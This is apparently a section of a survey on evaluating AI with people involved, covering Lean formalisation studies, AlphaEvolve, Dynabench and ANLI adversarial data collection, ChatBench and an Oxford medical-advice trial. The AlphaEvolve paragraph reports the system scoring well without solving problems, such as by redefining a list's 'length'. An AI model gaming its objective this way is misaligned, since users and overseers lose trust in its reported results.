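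An evaluation can now be called "interactive" without involving a person. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), a model working on a mathematics problem can check its intermediate claims with a judge that has the reference solution and answers "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant". This tests whether the model can use feedback. The judge's feedback is much more reliable than a real user's would be, because a mathematician working on an open problem has no reference solution to consult.

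### Mathematicians working with newer systems

Several members of the CheckMate team later ran a study that, unlike CheckMate, also had people work without AI. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) gave seven people six theorems with written proofs and asked them to translate the theorems and proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each person did three problems in one week with any AI tools they liked and three in another week without them, in random order. The participants recorded their screens, and experienced Lean users marked each result right or wrong.

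AI tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 50. They had no significant effect on time. Problems took an estimated 7 minutes longer with the tools, but the interval ran from 44 minutes shorter to 57 minutes longer, so the study could easily have missed a large time saving.

The recordings show that five of the seven people did most of the work themselves and used AI to complete lines or find existing results. One person with limited experience let the AI do nearly everything and solved only one of the six problems.

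This comparison measures uplift, but it put the people working alone at an extra disadvantage. They lost AI-based search tools for Lean's library as well as chatbots, and one participant said search was the main thing they had missed. Some of the 30 points may therefore come from the search tools. There was also no score for AI alone, so synergy is unknown. The sessions took place between May and August 2025, before coding agents became popular, and no published study seems to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models.

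Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has studied mathematicians using more recent systems, but without comparison groups. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 outside mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs to maximise a score that the user defines. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from them. The researchers found from interviews and logs that the mathematicians spent much of their effort working out what to ask for. AlphaEvolve often found ways to score well without solving the problem, in one case by creating a new type of list and changing what its "length" meant. The mathematician then had to close the loophole and start again.

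*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents work on a research problem while the user directs them. One early user, Marc Lackenby, asked it about an open question in group theory. The system produced a proof, but one of its reviewing agents found a flaw. Lackenby read the rejected proof anyway, saw a clever strategy in it, and realised how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. As with the rank-nullity reply, the wrong answer was useful because the user could tell which part of it was right.

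Zheng and colleagues argue that mathematical AI should be measured with a person involved by default. Their evidence is three success stories, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Their headline number, however, comes from testing the system on FrontierMath without a mathematician. For this test they built a special mode that skips the opening conversation, accepts no further input and must give a final answer within 48 hours. In this mode the system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time.

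## Dynabench: people writing test questions that models get wrong

In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website where people wrote test questions to make a model fail, rather than using the model to get something done as in HALIE and CheckMate. Other people checked the questions, and researchers used them to test models and train better ones. AI labs later reported scores on some of these questions as static benchmarks but did not adopt the live testing.

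The researchers wanted to fix two problems with static benchmarks. First, models were mastering them ever faster. According to Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), models took about 18 years to match people at reading the handwritten digits in MNIST, but only about a year to beat them on GLUE, a collection of language tests. Second, models could score well by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. In one dataset of questions about pictures, "2" was the correct answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", so a model could get many of them right without using the picture. A person who sees the model's answers will soon notice this pattern and can then ask how many dogs are in a picture that shows three.

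### One round of data collection

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, had already used the method to build a dataset called ANLI. Its task is natural language inference. A model reads a passage, called the context, and a statement, called the hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. "Entailment" means that the statement is definitely true given the context, "contradiction" means that it is definitely false, and "neutral" means neither. A round goes as follows:

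1. The researchers train the best model they can on existing data.
2. A paid worker receives a context and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
3. The model labels the hypothesis at once, and the worker sees the result. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why, and two other people label the example. If both agree with the writer, it counts as a confirmed error. If they disagree, a third person breaks the tie. The writer earns a bonus for each confirmed error.
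5. The researchers keep some of the confirmed errors as a test set. They train a new model on the remaining examples, including those the old model got right.
6. The new model replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

In the second round, one worker received a Wikipedia passage that described melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model chose entailment, perhaps because the sentence repeats so many words from the passage. The first checker agreed with the writer, the second chose neutral, and the third agreed with the writer, so the example went into the dataset. A confirmed label is therefore one that most people agreed on. A linguist who reviewed 500 examples from each round found 3–4% of them ambiguous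 or debatable.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that workers tried to fool | BERT | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models with more training data |
| Examples | about 19,000 | about 47,000 | about 103,000 |
| Confirmed errors, as a share of examples | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Average attempts per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa were leading language models at the time. Errors rose slightly in the third round because the texts were more varied, including news, fiction and court transcripts. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell to 6.92%. The models became harder to fool, but part of the drop after the first round may come from the change in rules, because writers with ten attempts could fail more times on the hardest contexts.

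### The validated model error rate

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned this share of confirmed errors into the platform's main measure:

validated model error rate = errors confirmed by other people ÷ all examples collected

If people write 1,000 examples, the model gets 400 wrong and checkers confirm 330 of those errors, the confirmed error rate is 33%. A lower rate means the model is harder to fool. Meta AI argued that the "real metric" for AI should be a model's error rate when it interacts with people, rather than its accuracy on a fixed test.

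Dynabench started with four tasks, all in English. Kiela and colleagues gave these figures in 2021:

| Task | What the model does | Rounds | Examples | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Labels a hypothesis | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Picks out the words in a passage that answer a question | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | Labels a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
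| Hate speech detection | Decides whether a statement is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and models differed. Trained analysts wrote the hate speech examples, while crowd workers wrote most of the examples for the other tasks, so the 43.90% rate for hate speech may reflect more skilled writers rather than a harder problem.

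The 33.24% figure for natural language inference doesn't seem to fit the definition. ANLI's three rounds account for about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples, and their combined error rate was 9.52%. Even if the model had failed on all the remaining examples, the overall rate would be about 10%. The 33.24% presumably describes the fourth round alone, which had just begun and produced about a thousand examples.

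These rates don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see a mistake. One of Meta AI's examples is a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and then says "It stinks" because the writer can't go back soon. Few real reviews are written to confuse a model. Kiela and colleagues chose to measure this worst case because they argue it matters most when people rely on a model in critical systems.

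### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues accept that people trying to trick a model may write unnatural text. An earlier question-answering study found that training only on questions written to trick a model made models worse at ordinary ones. Training on both kinds avoided this, so Kiela and colleagues recommend mixing them. For the sentiment task, they also had some workers edit sentences from real reviews, which gave more varied results than writing from scratch. These measures improve the training data, but the error rate is still based on text from people looking for mistakes.

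Workers may also focus on the quirks of the model they are testing. Kiela and colleagues suggest using several models with different designs at once, and continuing to test on questions from earlier rounds to catch old weaknesses that return. They add that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models.

The type of RoBERTa model that workers tried to fool in the second round scored 19.3% on that round's test set. BERT, an older model with nearly the same training data, scored 32.6%, about the same as guessing. The test set contained only examples that had fooled a RoBERTa model, so RoBERTa was bound to do badly, and the scores can't show which of the two is better at the task. Kiela and colleagues also concede that they can't guarantee the questions will suit future models.

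"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" predicts that the changing test will be the main obstacle to adoption, since scores from different rounds can't be meaningfully compared. It replies that researchers already accept this in annual machine translation contests. But all entrants in a given year's contest take the same test, whereas people on Dynabench write their questions for a particular model.

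*Dynaboard*, by Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, addressed part of the problem with a system that lets researchers upload a model instead of reporting its scores. The platform can then run old models on new test sets, which makes results on the saved questions comparable. A fair comparison of two live error rates would still require similar people to attack both models under the same rules.

The method is also expensive. An ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two earlier datasets built for the same task without a live model. Costs rise as models improve, because more attempts to fool them fail. In ANLI's third round, workers wrote about 12 examples for every confirmed error. Kiela and colleagues call the extra spending a "research bet" that harder questions will be useful for longer.

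Another difficulty is that software can't immediately tell whether a model's free-text answer, such as an essay or a piece of advice, is wrong. It can in the four original tasks, where the correct answer is a label or a phrase from a passage. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning free-text tasks into multiple-choice questions or asking the person who wrote the question whether the answer is good enough. The problem became more important after ChatGPT made free text the normal output of a language model.

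### Why progress can stall after three rounds

Facebook's researchers hoped for a "virtuous cycle" in which people found errors, training fixed them and people looked for new ones. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt worked out mathematically how much improvement such a cycle can guarantee.

Their basic design alternates between fitting a model and collecting data. They assume that a trained model always has a small error, ε (epsilon), on its training data. After each round of training, people find cases the model gets wrong. The next training set is an equal mixture of the original data and the errors of every model so far. At the end, the final answer for each case is the models' majority vote.

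If ε were zero, no two models would make the same mistake, so a vote among three would always be right. When ε is above zero, the models can share mistakes, but only rarely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the original data perfectly represent the cases of interest:

- The first model is wrong on at most ε of all cases.
- Half of the second model's training data are the first model's errors. To keep its overall error within ε, it can repeat at most 2ε of them. The two models are therefore both wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all cases. The second model alone is wrong on at most 2ε.
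- Each earlier model's errors make up a third of the third model's training data, so it can repeat at most 3ε of either set. It shares at most ε × 3ε = 3ε² with the first model and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second.

The vote fails only when at least two models are wrong, which happens on at most 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε² of cases. If ε is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 0.11% of the time, compared with up to 1% for a single model. Shirali and colleagues write the general result as O(ε²), meaning the error is at most a constant times ε².

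More rounds do not guarantee a better result. In some situations, the error never falls below ε²/8, no matter how long the process runs or how the researchers weight the data and the votes. This happens because each new set of errors dilutes the earlier ones. Once the training data have 100 equal parts, each part is only 1% of the total, so a model allowed a 1% error could get an entire part wrong again.

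The proof shows that progress can stall, but not how often it does. To find out, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 50 times on SNLI. No people took part in the simulations; software gave more weight to the examples that a model had misclassified. The average error levelled off above zero, although they had chosen data on which zero was possible. Runs that started badly also tended to stay bad.

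Wrong labels worsen the problem. If more than ε of the cases have random labels, those cases come to make up a substantial share of the training data, because no model can learn them and models keep getting them wrong. The debatable labels in ANLI could have a similar effect, though they aren't random.

Shirali and colleagues also analyse a hierarchical design, which treats a full three-round process as a single step. The three models vote, people find the errors that the vote still makes, and a second three-round process starts from the original data mixed with those errors. After a third such process, the three groups of models vote. This lowers the guaranteed error to O(ε³), although in the worst case it can't fall below ε³/2. If ε is 1%, ε² is one in 10,000 and ε³ is one in a million, before multiplying by the constants. The hierarchical design takes nine rounds of data collection instead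 of three, and the rounds must run in sequence because separate teams might find the same errors.

### Twenty rounds with real people

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran the cycle for 20 rounds. To make this feasible, they used only ten passages, from old books on subjects such as sound and yellow fever, and only two labels, entailed or not. Each round took about a day. They compared three ways of collecting training data, with 11,000 hypotheses for each: workers saw no model, the same model throughout, or a model retrained after every round.

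Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 examples without a model present. For the first four rounds, data from workers who saw no model gave the best results. By the twentieth round, models trained on data collected with the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than models trained on data from workers who saw no model. The best model scored 84.4% on the test, compared with 93.2% for people.

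The gains therefore appeared after the point where Shirali and colleagues' guarantee ends. The two results are compatible because the theory describes the worst case. Wallace and colleagues also measured a single model trained on all the data, rather than a vote among models from different rounds.

The adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues found that a small number of them was still better value than a large number of ordinary examples. The advantage was smaller for ALBERT, a newer model that workers had not been trying to fool. ALBERT scored 85.8% with the adversarial data and 83.1% with the ordinary data, so it made about 16% fewer errors with the adversarial data.

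On two outside test sets, none of the three methods made a clear difference, even compared with the model before the new training. Twenty rounds had improved the models' understanding of ten passages, but there was no sign that they had become better at inference in general. Wallace and colleagues hoped that using many more passages would produce broader gains, but their experiment could not test this.

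### From Facebook to MLCommons

A year after the launch, Facebook AI (2021) reported eight papers and 400,000 raw examples, and opened the platform to researchers who wanted to set up their own tasks. In *Dynatask*, Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) counted 24 tasks, 38 rounds of data collection and 559,229 examples. Researchers had used Dynabench to collect data such as hateful messages containing emoji, and difficult questions about images. Facebook had promised at the launch to pay the people who wrote examples for the four original tasks, but researchers who set up new tasks had to find and pay their own workers.

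Some later projects used the platform without its live testing. In a machine translation contest covering more than 10,000 language pairs, teams from Microsoft, Huawei, Tencent and Facebook uploaded models for automatic scoring, and the organisers collected no new examples on the site. In DataPerf, an image-labelling project, participants uploaded training data, and the platform trained models on it and scored them.

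Facebook then handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for MLPerf, which measures the speed of AI hardware. MLCommons said that the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and would host the DataPerf competition. It planned to use Dynabench to test datasets and training methods as well as models.

### Labs kept the questions

OpenAI used ANLI as a fixed test before Dynabench opened. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 scored 40.2% on the third round when the prompt included 50 solved examples, a result the paper describes as "signs of life". Meta AI was therefore wrong to say in its launch post that GPT-3 did no better than chance.

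Other developers did the same. Google's *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives scores on all three rounds for a model called FLAN, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), from Microsoft and Nvidia, compares that model with GPT-3 on the second round. Meta, formerly Facebook, used Dynabench's question-answering data as a fixed test in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In that paper's human evaluations, people compared two models' answers to prompts Meta had already collected, so they couldn't follow up a weak answer with a harder question. Meta did use red-teaming to find safety problems to fix, but this doesn't produce a standard error rate.

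A score on the saved questions measures something different from the live error rate. ANLI's test sets contain questions that BERT and RoBERTa got wrong in 2019. A newer model's score shows how well it answers those questions, but is weak evidence of how easily a person could find new ones that it gets wrong. The rounds' order of difficulty can also change from model to model. The three models that Nie and colleagues trained on all their data did worse on the third round than on the second, but FLAN scored 47.0% on the third and 43.9% on the second.

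Dynabench's design made its datasets easy to reuse as saved tests. Kiela and colleagues described the platform as "a fairly conservative departure from the status quo" because each round produced a dataset that worked with the usual measures. A lab can run a saved test on every new model with a script, but a live round requires paying people to try to make each model fail and to check the results. Writing questions that newer models get wrong has also become harder, partly because those models have much more knowledge, according to *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024).

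Many recent "dynamic" benchmarks have no human adversary. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes several, including LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, that automatically build new questions from recent web data every week or month. This helps keep the questions out of models' training data, but nobody adapts them to a particular model's weaknesses. *DeepFact* (2026) lists Dynabench and ANLI as examples of just one type of dynamic benchmark. For live human testing, labs instead adopted voting on Chatbot Arena.

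ANLI is still used as a static benchmark. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (2026) includes ANLI's second round in its tests of small models. Dynabench's code was still public in July 2025, when MLCommons appears to have last updated it, but no frontier lab seems to have published a validated error rate from a live round against one of its 2026 models.

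## ChatBench and the Oxford medical trial: the same questions with and without a user

HALIE's quiz had only six questions per subject, and models tested alone had to reply with a single letter. ChatBench, released by three Microsoft researchers in 2025, repeated the comparison with many more questions and a more realistic test of the model alone. The Oxford medical trial made a similar comparison for members of the public deciding what to do about an illness. Both studies measured people alone, models alone and the two together, but their results differed on whether a chatbot helps.

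### How ChatBench works

Chang and colleagues took 396 questions from five parts of MMLU: elementary, high school and college mathematics, conceptual physics, and moral scenarios. They kept only questions that had passed both an earlier review for errors and their own check with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

For the main ChatBench study, researchers recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They preregistered the study, recording their planned analyses before collecting the data. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller model from Meta. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. They earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

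The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two conditions for the nine chatbot questions. In the direct-to-AI condition, people could use the chatbot immediately. In the answer-first condition, they had to answer each question themselves before using it. The answer-first condition shows how the same person's answer changes with help, but someone who has already worked on a problem may use a chatbot differently. The released dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including some from two pilot studies that the main analysis leaves out.

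Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the question, to imitate someone who has a question in mind but no text to paste. This makes the task harder than it would be in real life for a student with a written problem sheet.

### One letter or a full answer

Chang and colleagues tested each model alone in two main ways. In the letter-only test, the model had to reply with A, B, C or D. In the free-text test, it received the question and the options with no further instructions, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer from the model's response. They ran every question 50 times per model.

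The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The letter-only scores are from the version with five solved examples, and the scores for people with the model are from the direct-to-AI condition.

| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78 | 74 | 99 | 92 |
| High school maths, GPT-4o | 41 | 49 | 85 | 70 |
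| College maths, GPT-4o | 28 | 44 | 73 | 52 |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55 | 96 | 97 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73 | 80 | 72 | 79 |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81 | 43 | 88 | 86 |
| High school maths, Llama | 45 | 30 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths, Llama | 40 | 30 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics, Llama | 46 | 57 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 |

On average, the letter-only scores differed from the pair scores by 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores by 10. The choice of test can also affect whether there is any synergy, meaning that people with the model beat both people alone and the model alone. They do so in seven of the ten rows when the model alone is scored on letter-only answers, but in only three when it is scored on free-text answers, and none of those three gains is statistically significant.

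Part of the gap that Lee and colleagues reported in HALIE therefore probably comes from their letter-only test. On ChatBench's elementary maths questions, people seem to double Llama's accuracy, from 43% to 86%, but Llama reached 88% by itself when it could write out its working. ChatBench can't show how much of HALIE's gap would disappear in the same way, because it used different models. Two of HALIE's four models had no training in following instructions, so they might have gained less from writing out their working.

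The free-text test, though better, still doesn't predict how well people will do. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-4o's free-text score was 25 points higher than Llama's. With users, its lead was 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. A company choosing between a large model and one small enough to run on a phone might decide differently after seeing the results with users.

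Predictions for individual questions were also weak. The correlation between a model's free-text accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was about 0.45. Some of the shortfall is noise, because only a few people answered each question with each model. But Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model. Predictions based on both the human-alone and AI-alone scores reached correlations of only 0.63 in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition.

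### How users lose and gain accuracy

In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after talking to the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%, while people using Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39% and better on 44%.

To find out how users lose accuracy, Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 free-text runs but that a user of the same model got wrong. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o. In 36% of them, GPT-4o gave a correct answer, which the user may have ignored. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%.

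Most of these users had not restated the question closely. They often asked a related but different question, or left out a fact that the problem needed. In one ChatBench question, a number rounds to 500, and the task is to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. A user who asks only how to round to the nearest hundred will get a correct explanation, but then has to apply it to the four numbers without help.

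The gains are harder to explain. Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model alone got right less than 10% of the time but that a user working with that model answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, so the user's wording or follow-up questions may have helped it. In about 10%, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. In the rest, the user chose correctly without getting the answer from the model, which happened more often with Llama. Some of those users must have spotted a mistake, but others may have guessed, since a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

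Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label how users phrased their questions and whether the chatbot's answers were correct, so the figures for both may contain labelling errors.

### The Oxford medical trial

Participants in Bean and colleagues' trial had to name an illness without answer options and decide which details of a long description mattered. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems. One describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Each scenario also includes the patient's lifestyle and medical history, much of it irrelevant to the problem.

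Participants answered two questions about each scenario. For one, they chose the service the patient needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (family doctor), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the right answer. For the other, participants named all the medical conditions they considered relevant. Four more doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions, and participants were correct if they named at least one condition on the list.

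The participants were UK adults sampled to resemble the national population. The researchers randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ and 301 to a control group. Command R+, made by Cohere, searches the internet before answering. Each person did up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. The researchers ran the conversations on Dynabench.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
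|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chooses the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a service. About 43% of all choices were correct, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

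The models' scores on exam questions predicted these results poorly. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, choosing questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, but fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. Tests with simulated patients also predicted real users' results poorly.

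### Where the right answers went

The table shows accuracy falling at two points. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversation with users they did so only about 69% of the time. Users then named a relevant condition in about a third of their final answers. This second drop was larger, and it came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition.

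Transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely show that performance dropped in conversation partly because users left out symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards one explanation. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the user gave more detail. In two others, the model focused too much on a minor detail, in one case the words "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to someone in a UK scenario.

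Users then had to choose among the suggestions, with little help from the models. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

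Many users in the trial received a correct suggestion and didn't use it. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), gives only part of the explanation when it attributes the risk to chatbots' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information.

The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between models and users. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, and wrong conditions weren't penalized, so a longer list was more likely to succeed. If the models alone listed more conditions than the 1.33 that users did, part of their advantage came from the length of their lists. List length couldn't affect the question about services, because everyone had to choose one option, and GPT-4o and Command R+ alone still did significantly better on it than the people who used them.

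### Old models and invented patients

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published the results in February 2026, when all three models were out of date. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

No published study seems to have repeated the trial with newer models and real users. Most tests of newer systems don't involve users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how urgently the product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, tells people to seek care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) followed up with five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models gave the right advice 63.6% of the time on exam-style prompts and 70.1% of the time on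 messages written as a patient might write them. Test format therefore still matters for 2026 models, as it did in ChatBench. But researchers wrote the patient-style messages, so the test can't measure what happens when real patients leave something out.

Benchmark cases arrive with the patient's problem already turned into a clear description. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing step the "preformulation gap". Doctors do this work by asking questions. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A model that asked good questions could recover many of the symptoms the Oxford participants left out, though the user would still have to recognise the right suggestion.

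Newer models may well be better at both, but a model's high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that its users will answer correctly. GPT-4o answered 99% of ChatBench's elementary maths questions correctly by itself, while people using it answered 92% correctly.

Another objection is that the participants were not ill. Someone who is ill can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. They may also be frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and suggest moving to more realistic tests once models succeed on these. They also chose common conditions, which people may recognise without help, so a chatbot might be more useful for rare ones.

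### Why a chatbot helped in one study but not the other

In ChatBench, people did better with a model than alone in nine of the ten rows, whereas in the Oxford trial people with a model did no better or worse than the control group. Much of the difference probably comes from what people without a model were able to use. ChatBench told them not to use outside tools, so it measured the benefit of a chatbot over no help at all. Most of the Oxford control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's, so that trial measured the benefit of a chatbot over the internet. ChatBench's users also had four answers to choose from, which makes it easier to recognise a correct one.

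The two studies' results are more consistent on synergy. As in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs generally did worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger than the person. In the Oxford trial, the models alone chose the right service 56% of the time on average, about 13 percentage points more often than people did with or without them. In ChatBench, GPT-4o alone beat people alone in maths and physics, and the pairs scored 7 to 21 points below GPT-4o's free-text scores.

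Llama's results on moral scenarios don't match the meta-analysis, which found gains on average when people outperformed the AI. People scored 79% alone, Llama scored 49% alone, and people using Llama scored 72%. The drop from 79% to 72% is not statistically significant, but there is no sign of synergy either.

Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and either way they did worse than the AI alone.

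### Estimating synergy with a statistical model

Average scores can't show whether some people are better than others at working with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed ChatBench's data to find out. They used item response theory, a method that lets exam designers compare candidates who answered different questions. It gives each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and then calculates:

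probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

Riedl and Weidmann give each person two abilities, θ (theta) for working alone and κ (kappa) for working with AI. Each question has a difficulty β (beta) for people working alone, and γ (gamma) is how much that difficulty changes when they have AI. The formula uses θ − β for a person alone and κ − (β + γ) for a person with AI. The "boost" a person gets from AI is κ − θ.

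The same boost can produce different gains in accuracy. On a question of difficulty 0, with γ also at 0, a one-unit boost raises accuracy from 27% to 50% for a person with ability −1, but only from 88% to 95% for a person with ability 2.

Working alone, most participants answered just three questions, too few to measure anyone's ability precisely. The method therefore pulls each person's estimate towards the group average and tracks the remaining uncertainty. Riedl and Weidmann make claims about the whole group, not individuals.

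ChatBench estimates that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. It calls these gains synergy, but they are uplift because they are measured against people working alone. The raw differences between average scores in the direct-to-AI table are about 20 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Llama, so Llama's figure in particular depends on the statistical adjustments and on which conversations the analysis includes.

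### Did the pairs beat the AI?

Riedl and Weidmann also report that GPT-4o alone scored 71%, lower than people using it, and that Llama alone scored 39%, lower than the average person. Both scores match ChatBench's letter-only results. In the free-text results, averaged the same way over all 396 questions, GPT-4o scored 87% and Llama 64%. By that measure, GPT-4o alone did better than people using it, who averaged about 78%, and Llama alone did better than the average person, who got 55.5% right.

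The same problem affects ChatBench's finding that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve alone". ChatBench counted a question as unsolvable if the model's letter-only accuracy was 50% or lower. For Llama, many elementary maths questions would fall into that group even though it could usually solve them in an ordinary conversation, so users may have copied a correct answer.

As a check, Riedl and Weidmann applied a similar analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people judged reviews or answered logic questions, most of them with fixed advice from an AI. On all 23 items that the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that gains on questions the AI can't solve come from conversation. But the advice on those items was always wrong, whereas a ChatBench user could get a right answer from a model that had failed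 the letter-only test.

Their best evidence for synergy comes from another version of the analysis, which uses the free-text scores. In cases where the person and the model would each probably be wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have done by always relying on whichever partner was more likely to be right on that question.

They also compared pairs with a perfect chooser, who gives the right answer whenever either partner has it. If a person has a 30% chance of being right, the model has a 40% chance and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so a perfect chooser scores 58%. A pair that does better must sometimes find answers that neither partner would find alone. On the same hard questions, people well above average at working with AI beat this limit by an estimated 7 points, but the interval is 0.2 to 13.5,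 so the true difference may be close to zero.

### Who works well with AI

People who were good at answering questions alone were only somewhat more likely to do well with AI, with a correlation of 0.34 between the two abilities. The correlation was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three, so the skills may seem separate partly because solo ability was measured poorly. The top of the margin of error for that group was 0.79. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 62%, so solo ability leaves at least 38% of the differences in working with AI unexplained.

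Weaker participants gained the most, and the variance between participants was 59% smaller with AI. Part of this is a ceiling effect, because people who already get most questions right have little room to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann think the separate skill involves theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and intends. They had GPT-4.1 rate each user's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as giving the chatbot information it lacked or questioning a mistake. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not clearly better alone. The ratings also predicted the quality of the chatbot's replies, even after the researchers accounted for message length and the number of turns.

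The ratings are a loose measure of theory of mind, since a user could also earn credit for saying "hello" or "thanks". A message that includes all the necessary information may get a good reply whether or not its writer thought about what information the chatbot had. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge their data can't show that theory of mind causes better results. An experiment could test this by training some randomly chosen users to think about what information the model needs.

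## METR's developer trial and its time-horizon measure

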